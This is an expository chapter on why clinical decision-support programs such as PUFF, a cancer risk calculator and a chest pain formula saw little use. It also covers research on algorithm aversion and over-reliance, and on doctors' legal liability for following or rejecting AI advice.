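PUFF interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, *PUFF*, 1983). The hospital's laboratory measured, among other things, how much air a patient's lungs held and how well the patient could move air in and out. A specialist would then study the figures and dictate a report. PUFF drafted that report without asking the doctor any questions.

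Its developers built the first version with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without the knowledge of infections. That version required a user to answer questions, as MYCIN did, and Aikins and colleagues judged that it would have been impractical in a hospital. They rewrote the rules for the hospital's own minicomputer, which already held the test results. The new version looked up the facts it needed in a file. The specialist read the draft, corrected it if necessary and signed it.

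PUFF handled about ten patients a day and had processed more than 4,000 cases between 1979 and the 1983 account. The specialists accepted about 85% of its reports without changes. Most of their edits added a comparison with the patient's earlier tests, which PUFF could not make. The patent *Pulmonary diagnostic system* cites a similar acceptance rate, 75%, for Micropuff, a lung-test program for personal computers. These rates measure use and approval more reliably than accuracy, since a busy specialist may sign a plausible draft without checking it closely.

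PUFF entered daily use even though its accuracy test was less demanding than MYCIN's. On 144 new cases, the program agreed 96% of the time with the specialist who had supplied its knowledge and 89% of the time with a specialist from another medical center. The two specialists agreed with each other 92% of the time. Ratings of a disease counted as agreeing even if they differed by one degree of severity, so "mild" matched "moderate".

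PUFF immediately saved specialists time, because checking a draft was quicker than analysing the results and dictating a report. The technicians had hardly any extra work. A MYCIN consultation, by contrast, would have taken the doctor half an hour or more, and mainly benefited the patient.

However, other differences between PUFF and MYCIN may also explain PUFF's success. Interpreting lung tests is a narrower task than treating infections, all the data came from one laboratory, and the staff there were already comfortable with computers. The developers chose the task partly for these reasons. PUFF's success is good evidence about which tasks suit such a program, but it does not show that MYCIN would have succeeded if the team had connected it to the laboratory's computers. Still, according to an introduction to the chapter by Aikins and colleagues, only two medical AI systems had reached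 routine use by the end of the field's first decade, and neither required a doctor to consult it directly.

### A cancer calculator in general practice

The ECASS trial in England suggests that computerised patient records have not solved MYCIN's problem, even though they already put the facts on the doctor's screen. Rubin, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic clinical decision support tool for assessing stomach symptoms in primary care*, studied a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of having undiagnosed cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. They recruited 42 general practices and randomly assigned half to receive it. A doctor from the research team visited each of these practices to explain the tool, and technical support was available throughout.

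Patient recruitment ran from November 2015 to December 2017. In that time, five general practitioners (GPs) used the calculator on eight patients. Practices with the calculator identified 434 eligible patients, so uptake was around 2%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers lost three practices' usage data when somebody removed the software.

The researchers interviewed nine GPs in the practices that had the tool. Seven complained that it did not work properly with their record system, six that it was slow, and four that it crashed the record system. Five said they did not have enough time during appointments. GPs had to open the calculator separately, and three reported that it failed to fill in the patient's details automatically. One explained that GPs often type symptoms as ordinary text, which the calculator could not read. Similarly, Stanford's doctors would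 have had to retype laboratory results that were already on a computer, because the program could not use them from there. Today's language models can read ordinary text, so they could use the symptoms GPs type, but GPs would still be short of time.

The calculator also faced problems other than poor fit. Local health authorities introduced new restrictions on installing software, which caused long delays in one region. New national guidelines on suspected cancer came out early in the trial, and some GPs felt that these made the calculator unnecessary. Three said that it did not help them make decisions. GPs also rarely needed it, since only ten of the 530 patients across both groups of practices turned out to have the cancer. Rubin and colleagues conclude that GPs would probably use even a well-integrated version infrequently.

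The trial also gives reason to be cautious about relying on pilots and interviews. An earlier nine-month pilot of the calculator in 439 practices did not report the problems with the record system. The GPs' accounts of how much they used the calculator matched the computer records only loosely, and one claimed to use it "quite often". Many GPs liked the idea of such a tool, and six thought they would be most likely to use one with anxious patients they considered low-risk. That might be worthwhile, but the calculator was meant to help find cancers that GPs would otherwise miss.

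### Prompts and interruptions

GPs had to open the ECASS calculator themselves. Rubin and colleagues decided against having it display a warning automatically whenever a patient's record suggested a risk, because of prompt fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

Overriding a warning is often the right decision, particularly when the disease is rare. Suppose 19 in every 1,000 patients have the cancer, about the rate in the trial. Suppose also that a warning appears for 90% of the patients with the cancer and 10% of the others (both percentages are invented). It would appear for about 17 patients who have the cancer and 98 who do not, so about 85% of the warnings would be false alarms. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring good advice. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may also dismiss a correct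 warning.

Research on prompts is mixed. Rubin and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis by Roshanov and colleagues of 162 randomised trials, which identified prompt fatigue as a strong reason for the failure of decision support systems. It also found that systems did better when doctors had to give a reason for overriding the advice. ONCOCIN's doctors had objected to this requirement for trivial dose changes, and the designers kept it only for larger ones. They were also working on a version in which the doctor entered a treatment plan first, and the program flagged it only if it was significantly worse than the program's own. This reduces interruptions, but it works only if the program can reliably tell a worse plan from one that is merely different. In MYCIN's blinded test, even specialists often disagreed about which treatments were acceptable.

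It is hard to say how much good fit helps in general. One review cited by Rubin and colleagues found that decision support systems improved doctors' performance in 64% of 97 studies. A later review, by Kwan and colleagues in 2020, found small to moderate improvements in care and concluded that nobody had established what predicts a meaningful improvement.

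## Trust and benefits that users do not notice

The GPs in the ECASS trial had practical reasons not to use the cancer calculator, which was slow and crashed their record system. Emergency doctors at a Pittsburgh hospital in the 1980s had a much easier tool, a worksheet that took a minute at most and estimated whether a patient with chest pain had a dangerous heart condition. They hardly ever used it, even though its estimates were reasonably accurate and a large trial elsewhere had gone well.

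### The chest pain instrument

The condition was acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. American hospitals were admitting 1.5 million people a year to coronary care units on suspicion of it, and about half turned out not to have it. Pozen, D'Agostino and Selker (1984) used data on 2,801 patients to develop a "predictive instrument" that would help doctors avoid these unnecessary admissions. It was a logistic regression formula, which has this form:

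p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇))

Here p is the probability of ischaemia and e is about 2.718. Each x is 1 if the patient has a particular finding and 0 if not. Each b is a weight for how strongly that finding predicted ischaemia in earlier patients. Four of the findings come from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

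The trial covered 2,320 patients at six New England hospitals. When doctors had the probability, coronary care admissions fell by 30% among patients without ischaemia. Pozen and colleagues reported no increase in missed cases and estimated that widespread use could prevent more than 250,000 admissions a year.

As with the Leeds program for abdominal pain, research staff had done some of the work. An assistant had calculated the probability and handed it to the doctor. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tested the formula at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, where doctors had to work out the probability themselves. In the first phase, nurses asked the history questions and doctors read the ECG. A randomly chosen half of the worksheets included a table for looking up the probability.

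The formula remained accurate in the new hospital. It gave patients with ischaemia an average probability of 52.5%, compared with 28.1% for the others, and the number of patients it predicted would have ischaemia at each level of risk correlated closely with the number who did. Corey and Merenstein still called its ability to separate the two groups only moderate, because a cut-off low enough to catch nearly every case would also include many patients without ischaemia.

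In the second phase, the researchers dropped the consent forms and the randomisation, which they thought had annoyed busy staff. They put the worksheets in a convenient dispenser and told doctors to use them at their discretion. Doctors used them for two of 71 eligible patients (2.8%). Even in the first phase, staff had enrolled only 58 of 462.

Corey and Merenstein then interviewed the six doctors who had used the worksheet most. None said the probability gave them new information, and none wanted to keep using the worksheet. Only one thought the time it took was a problem, so the explanation MYCIN's designers gave for that system's lack of use does not apply here.

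The doctors may have been right. Among patients admitted to any monitored bed in the first phase, the share without ischaemia was 39% with the plain worksheet and 25% with the table, but there were only 33 such patients and the difference could easily be due to chance. The only statistically significant benefit was in the intermediate care unit, where the share fell from 71% to zero among 16 patients. In the coronary care unit it rose from 18% to 45%, which could also be due to chance. Corey and Merenstein say their results do not support a claim of overall benefit.

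### One decision in sixteen

Corey and Merenstein also suggested that the benefit was real but too rare for a doctor to notice. They estimated that the 30% reduction in unnecessary coronary care admissions in the large trial meant a different decision for only one in 16 patients with chest pain. This implies that about 21 in every 100 such patients had been admitted unnecessarily, and that preventing 30% of those admissions changes about six decisions.

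The six doctors in the interviews had very little experience to judge from. They accounted for 64% of the 58 enrolled patients, or about six patients each, and only half of the worksheets had the table. A typical doctor had therefore seen the probability for about three patients. If the rate of one in 16 applied in Pittsburgh, the chance that this doctor had seen the table change even one decision was 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18%. At that rate, using the worksheet for all 71 patients in the second phase would have changed four or five decisions across the department.

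Even then, a doctor might not notice the benefit. A patient who avoids coronary care because of the worksheet goes home or to an ordinary bed and nothing goes wrong, as the doctor would expect for most patients with minor conditions. The benefit is visible only when somebody counts admissions across hundreds of patients. Anyone selling a tool to prevent rare harms, including harms from AI, has the same difficulty.

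The formula's mistakes were much easier to see. A patient whose ECG clearly showed a heart attack could get the same probability as one with an old right bundle branch block, a fault in how electrical signals travel through the heart. More than one doctor complained about such weaknesses unprompted. According to Corey and Merenstein, doctors who had seen such an obvious error no longer found the formula credible in later cases.

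Doctors may also have understood the benefit but not valued it much. In a commentary published with the study, Gehlbach argues that doctors care far more about missing a disease than about admitting a healthy patient, and that most decision aids tell them to do less. In a letter of November 1984, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices*, a practising emergency doctor was uncomfortable that the rate of missed diagnoses in the large trial had been 2.5% in the control period and 3.3% in the experimental period. Pozen and colleagues did not regard this as an increase, but a doctor who might send home a patient with a heart attack could reasonably want stronger evidence.

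### Learning from a tool without using it

A later trial found a benefit that did not depend on anyone using the formula. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, studied how family practice residents at a 100-bed rural hospital decided whether to send patients with suspected ischaemia to coronary care or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In November 1987 Green described the formula at a departmental conference and showed how heavily the residents had been using coronary care. For a year starting the following July, residents received pocket cards with the probabilities one week and returned them the next.

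The cards were easy to read. A patient whose main complaint was chest pain, with no other findings, had a 19% probability of ischaemia. A previous heart attack and use of nitroglycerin for chest pain raised the probability to 37%, and the most abnormal ECG raised it to 90%.

| Period | Situation | Patients placed in coronary care | Patients who had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | Before the talk | 97 of 108 (90%) | 22% |
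| January to June 1988 | After the talk, before the cards | 28 of 50 (56%) | 24% |
| July 1988 to June 1989 | Cards in alternate weeks | 48 of 89 (54%) | 17% |
| July to December 1989 | After the cards | 29 of 45 (64%) | 18% |

During the trial, residents sent 57% of patients to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the large drop had happened before it began. By then the residents were identifying patients with heart attacks about as well as the formula did at its best.

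Green and Mehr think the talk taught residents which findings to look for. Months later the residents could not remember the probabilities on the cards, but they could name the factors behind them. Knowing the factors may have been enough, because sending patients to coronary care if they had more than two worked as well as using the full formula.

This is a plausible explanation, but Green and Mehr thought of it after seeing the results. More than two years separated the first two periods, and the residents had changed. However, the hospital's private doctors kept sending patients to coronary care at about the old rate, which makes a general change in practice less likely. In an editorial on the study, Hagen (1997) points out that the residents had received more than one talk. Senior staff had commented on doubtful admissions for months afterwards, and such feedback often changes what doctors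 do.

If Green and Mehr are right, low uptake is a poor measure of what a tool has achieved, and residents who ignored the cards lost nothing, because they had already learned what the cards could teach them. Similarly, much of the improvement in the Leeds program came with the paper forms.

Written information alone had less effect at the urban teaching hospital that Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) studied. In alternating periods, they supplied doctors with risk estimates and recommendations on flowsheets and stickers, with no personal contact. The study covered 1,921 patients with chest pain. Doctors admitted 52% of patients when they had the information and 51% when they did not. Coronary care admissions were 10% with or without the information, so there may have been little left to improve.

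### Printing the score automatically

The formula's developers blamed its poor uptake partly on inconvenience. In *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED* (2002), a trade article, Joni Beshansky of the New England Medical Center recalls that nobody wanted to carry a calculator around. The team then tried a wall chart, but staff pinned other notices over it. In 1993 manufacturers built a revised version of the formula into the ECG machine, which printed the probability at the top of the recording without doctors having to do anything extra.

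A trial of this version covered 10,689 patients at ten hospitals. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports modest gains that varied by hospital and doctor. Among patients without ischaemia at hospitals with plenty of coronary care beds, the share sent to coronary care fell from 15% to 12%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The clearest change was among patients seen by unsupervised residents, who sent 56% home when the machine printed the score and 45% when it did not.

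Experienced doctors had less to gain. *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) tested the same system in rural Colorado, where admitting patients to coronary care often means sending them to another hospital. Across 1,861 patients, doctors' diagnoses of heart attack were right 86.8% of the time without the score and 89.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With or without the score, they sent home about half of the patients who did not have ischaemia.

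Doctors also did not always see the automatically printed score. The newest machines printed it on a second sheet, and Westfall and colleagues learned of several occasions when the doctor had not received that sheet or staff had bypassed the calculation. They had no record of when a doctor took the score into account. Better integration had removed the effort of using the formula, but a doctor who was already making good decisions still had little reason to look at the score.

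### What doctors said they wanted

Doctors were not especially hostile to computers even before most of them had used one for advice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 doctors about programs that would act as consultants. They asked the doctors to rate possible features and converted the answers to a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

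| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explains its decisions to the doctor | 1.42 |
| Is portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Shows an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Takes little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never makes an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never makes an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Becomes the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

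Doctors ranked explanation first among the features they wanted in an advice program, and perfect accuracy near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program as good as a human expert if it could justify its advice, but would reject one that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The doctors did not expect such programs to reduce the need for specialists or damage a doctor's self-image. They were more worried about government control, rising costs and patients blaming the computer for errors.

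The sample probably made doctors look more enthusiastic than they were. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford-affiliated doctors who had not signed up, and only 41% of those who received the questionnaire returned it. Doctors in private practice, for whom researchers were designing many of the systems, had lower expectations than academics.

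The survey also recorded what doctors thought they would want, which can differ from what they do. Low effort scored only 0.35, yet effort was a main reason MYCIN's designers kept it off the wards. Doctors said they could tolerate errors, but a few obvious ones discredited the chest pain formula in Pittsburgh. That formula was also easy to understand, because it used only seven findings, all listed on the worksheet. The doctors could see why it gave a heart attack and an old bundle branch block the same probability, and this made them trust it less.

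### Formulas against expert judgement

Gehlbach suggests that doctors resist such tools because they overrate their own intuition and dislike competition from a computer. The claim about competition is hard to reconcile with Teach and Shortliffe's survey, although people may not admit to feeling threatened. The claim about intuition has much better evidence, because psychologists have been comparing experts with simple formulas for almost a century.

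In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave an answer for every man.

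When Paul Meehl reviewed the subject in a 1954 book, there were about 20 such comparisons, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in essentially all of them. Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from medical diagnoses to business failures. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter, such as 60% correct against 50%. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%.

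The comparisons often favored the expert, who in most studies had all the information that went into the formula and more. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts did consistently better and could not find one. Experience made little difference, and feedback did not close the gap. In one study, judges who learned the right answer after each of 861 cases still did much worse than an equation with four equally weighted variables.

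Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used a personality test to distinguish psychosis from neurosis, and fitted an equation to each clinician's own ratings. Each equation captured only how that clinician tended to weigh the test scores. Yet for all 29, the equation predicted patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician did, because it applied the same weights every time.

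These results make a strong case for formulas, but they don't show that every hospital should have adopted one. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less, but a system that needed a research assistant to enter the data did not. Most of the studies also compared formulas with experts instead of testing whether formulas helped experts, and independent tests of aids for abdominal pain found no clear advantage over unaided doctors. The general record is a reason to test a formula locally and to distrust a professional's confidence that it is unnecessary.

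### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people reject formulas that would outperform them. In their first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of business school admissions officers. They received real information about past students, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how well each student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

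The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were. A second saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, with $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

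People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than they did. Four more experiments gave the same general result, bringing the total to 2,367 participants. In one of them, participants chose between the model's predictions and another participant's, so they were not just favouring their own work. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

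The Pittsburgh doctors' reaction to the bundle branch error fits this account. But participants in the experiment got feedback after every case and had only a few dollars at stake, while an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient. The participants were also mostly students or online workers with no professional experience of the task.

They also had to choose one method for all ten predictions, which people taking advice rarely have to do. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found in three experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. PUFF also let specialists correct its drafts before signing, and they accepted most drafts unchanged. The same paper cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made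 fewer errors. Better-run firms may be more likely to use algorithms, so the survey does not prove that the algorithms caused the difference.

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments on how far people follow advice. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom.

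The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another adviser's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues varied where people thought the advice came from. Dietvorst and colleagues also suggest that people may trust an algorithm they have no experience with. The Pittsburgh doctors met all the conditions that reduce trust: they were professionals, the alternative was their own judgement, and they had seen the formula make mistakes. A member of the public asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may meet none of them.

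Information about performance can change some people's minds. Beckstead (2020) reanalysed ten earlier experiments and found that patients preferred a human provider to a medical AI only when the two had performed equally well. When patients knew that the AI was better, they clearly preferred it. The experiments had seemed to show that patients always prefer a human. More recently, *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided between a human decision-maker and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number of people moved towards it, but a significant number did not.

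### Over-reliance and the value of explanations

Greater trust is an improvement only if the advice is good. Under-reliance means rejecting good advice, and over-reliance means accepting bad advice that one could have recognised as bad. Lay people who follow a forecast more closely because they are told it comes from an "algorithm" will do better if the algorithm is good and worse if it is not.

Over-reliance on the chest pain formula would mean sending home a patient with ischaemia because the score was low. The trials of the printed score give some reassurance. In the 1998 trial, doctors admitted 96% of patients with heart attacks or unstable angina to a monitored unit whether or not the score was on the ECG. In rural Colorado they sent home 3.0% of patients with ischaemia when the score was available and 5.2% when it was not. But missed heart attacks in the same study rose from zero to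 1.3% of cases, and the numbers were too small to show whether the score made such errors more or less common.

Whether explanations help depends on how they change reliance. Suppose a program is right in a share p of cases, and a user working alone is right in a share h. If the user accepts the advice in a share a of cases, regardless of whether it is correct, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, their accuracy is:

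a × p + (1 − a) × h

In a hypothetical example, a user is right 70% of the time and a program is right 80% of the time. If the user accepts half of the program's advice, the user's final answers are right 75% of the time. An explanation that persuades the user to accept 90% of the advice raises this to 79%. With a program that is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers the user's accuracy from 65% to 61%. In both cases the explanation has only increased reliance on the program, so the user can never do better than the more accurate of the two working alone.

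A useful explanation helps the user tell good advice from bad. Suppose that, with the better program, the user accepts 90% of the correct advice but only 30% of the incorrect advice, and is right in 70% of the cases where they reject it. Their accuracy is then about 87%, higher than that of either the user or the program alone.

MYCIN's explanations could in principle help in this way, because typing WHY displayed the rule the program was applying, and a specialist could see whether the rule was wrong. A language model can explain any answer in fluent English, which largely meets the demand ranked first by the doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's study. But it can justify a wrong answer just as fluently, and the justification may not describe how the model reached that answer. Asking users whether they find such explanations helpful, or counting how often they accept the advice, does not show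 whether the explanations improve users' judgement or only make them rely on the model more. A test would have to include cases where the advice is wrong and measure how often users reject it.

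## Liability and legal duty

A doctor who follows bad advice from a program, or rejects good advice, may have to defend the decision in court. There is little evidence that this risk kept early medical expert systems from being used, although it is a common explanation. Legal scholars have raised the same concern about today's medical AI. In some circumstances, the law gives people a reason to adopt a safety device.

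### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that American and German courts share this framework, but that in the United States a lay jury usually decides which side's hired experts to believe, while German judges routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

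Whether a doctor breached the duty depends on the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a competent professional. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that courts traditionally based this standard on custom, so a doctor had to show the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which makes it easier for a jury to find a common practice careless. Many claims settle before reaching a jury, but the lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

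Product liability applies to manufacturers and concerns the product rather than anyone's conduct at the time of the injury. A typical claim is that the design was unreasonably dangerous. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, note that AI complicates the legal position of both doctors and manufacturers, particularly when they cannot explain why a system made a recommendation.

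### Following and rejecting advice

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the cases a doctor could face, using the example of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much higher one, and the doctor follows the recommendation or rejects it. If the patient comes to no harm, she has no claim. That leaves four cases in which the treatment injures her:

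| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Was the advice right for her? | Doctor's legal risk if courts follow custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Follows it | No | Low |
| Standard dose | Rejects it and gives the high dose | Yes | High |
| High dose | Follows it | No | High |
| High dose | Rejects it and gives the standard dose | Yes | Low |

The doctor's risk depends only on the dose the patient received, whatever the AI advised. In the last case, the doctor ignored advice that would have helped the patient, but is fairly safe from liability because most other doctors would have given the same dose. As MedTech Dive summarises the argument, doctors therefore have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they already intended to do. AI used this way could still catch accidental departures from standard care, but it could never improve on that standard.

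A patient harmed by wrong advice that the doctor followed might also sue the developer, or the hospital that installed the system. If the doctor rejected correct advice, it is hard to see what the developer did wrong. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that the prospect of liability is likely to influence doctors, hospitals and developers, and a hospital's lawyers may veto a system that its doctors would happily use.

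### Legal fears and the early systems

MYCIN's evaluators listed its legal implications as an open question in 1979, but its designers did not mention the law when they explained why they had kept it off the wards. Clyma and Lancaster did not include the law among the main obstacles they identified for the Leeds program, and Pittsburgh doctors did not give it as a reason for abandoning the chest pain worksheet. Gill drew attention to the legal implications of commercial expert systems but mainly blamed management. None of these accounts attributes the end of a particular system to a lawsuit or a lawyer's advice. However, they cover only some of the systems that fell out of use, so lawsuits or legal advice may have ended others.

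Teach and Shortliffe surveyed doctors on whether computer consultants would cause "serious legal and ethical problems", giving malpractice as the example. On a scale from −2 (likely) to +2 (unlikely), the average answer was 0.32, or slightly unlikely. Opinions varied widely, so a substantial minority probably expected trouble. The same doctors firmly opposed making such a program the standard for acceptable practice. Their opposition would make sense as a legal precaution, because a doctor who departed from the program's advice would then be departing from the standard of care. But they may simply have trusted their own judgement more.

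Fear of lawsuits may also have discouraged use without anyone mentioning it. Emergency doctors who worried more about missing a heart attack than about admitting a healthy patient may have been thinking partly of lawsuits. But few doctors used these systems, so courts had few occasions to decide who was responsible for the systems' advice. On this evidence, liability was at most a secondary reason that early medical systems went unused, and effort, staffing and doubtful benefits explain more.

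### What mock jurors decided

Tobia and colleagues tested the prediction that doctors are safest from liability when they give standard care. In March 2020 they asked a nationally representative sample of American adults to each read one of the four cases in the table. The hospital in the story routinely used an approved AI system. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the high dose was 4,500 mg. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

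Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers excluded 693 for failing comprehension checks and 11 for other reasons. The results held when the researchers included everyone, which matters because excluding a third of the sample could distort a comparison between groups, especially as the remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people.

Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from four German academic hospitals. The doctors took the role of a medical expert in the case, since experts largely decide such cases in Germany.

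| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Participants rated a doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the standard dose no better than one who followed the advice, and in 2020 slightly worse. If they had cared only about custom, they would have rated the two doctors who gave the standard dose highest. In every group, they gave the lowest rating to the doctor who defied both the AI and standard practice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that potential jurors consider both custom and what the AI recommended, and that the law may even encourage doctors to follow AI advice.

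This effect was much weaker in the later American survey. The benefit of following standard advice rather than rejecting it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. For high-dose advice, the difference fell from 0.54 points to 0.13, a difference that could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues call following and rejecting high-dose advice statistically equivalent, but their lenient test counted any difference under half a standard deviation as equivalent. The 2020 difference also passed that test, even though it was statistically significant. The later results therefore give good reason to doubt that following unusual advice is especially dangerous, but only weak evidence that it protects a doctor.

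The experiments also simplified the legal process. Participants heard no opposing experts, did not deliberate with other jurors, and gave ratings rather than verdicts. They all knew that the patient had been harmed, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment also has to consider how likely harm is. In a hypothetical example, following the AI's advice would harm 10% of similar patients, and 20% of those harmed would win a lawsuit, so the doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit is 2%. If rejecting the advice would harm only 2% of patients, the risk is 1% even if half of those harmed would win. A doctor with good grounds for thinking the AI is wrong can therefore reduce the legal risk by overruling it, although jurors would judge that decision more harshly if the patient were harmed.

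### Radiologists and the AI that saw the bleed

Unlike the dosage experiments, a study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, published in NEJM AI, included a comparison with a doctor who had no AI. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that more than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one lawsuit, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the bleed, and whether participants learned its error rate.

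Without AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something the software detects.

A hospital that buys a reasonably good detector should usually face less overall legal risk than one that doesn't, because its radiologists will miss fewer bleeds. Suppose that radiologists without AI would miss ten bleeds, and that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. At the rate in the study, patients would win about 5.6 of them. If the AI flags eight of the ten bleeds and radiologists act on six of those flags, they still miss two flagged bleeds and two unflagged ones, and patients win about 2.5 lawsuits (2 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.50). Radiologists would have to ignore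 at least seven of the eight flags before the AI increased the number of lost lawsuits. This estimate is crude because it treats the share of participants who sided with the patient as the hospital's chance of losing.

Individual radiologists have less reason to be reassured. Most of the flags on a busy list may be false alarms, as in the earlier example of cancer warnings, but each one a radiologist overrules could become evidence in a lawsuit. The safest response for the radiologist is to order more tests whenever the AI raises a flag, which costs money and exposes healthy patients to unnecessary procedures.

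Telling jurors about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often its all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein suspects that many people assume AI is close to perfect. A hospital that measures its system's error rates on its own patients would therefore have a better idea of whether the system works and evidence to present in court.

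When the radiologist looks at the AI's result also affects how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State describes a follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which mock jurors again considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed flagged by AI. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result. This is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the added legal risk. But reading every scan twice takes longer, so a hospital that bought the system to save time would lose some of that benefit.

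Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for now is to confirm a doctor's own judgement. She also thinks jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice as the systems become more accurate and common. Doctors could then be at risk of liability for not using AI.

### The tugs without radios

An American court applied similar reasoning to radio, a much older technology. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost the last barge in its tow. Radio forecasts had warned of worsening weather, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The crews of the two tugs missed the forecasts because they had only their own private radios, which were not working.

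In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Hand (1932) upheld the ruling against the tugs, even though most companies did not supply their tugs with radios. Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", in the central passage that Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces for students. He concluded that courts, not the industry, must decide what precautions are necessary. The court technically found the tugs "unseaworthy", but its reasoning concerned what a prudent owner would do, which is also the basis of negligence.

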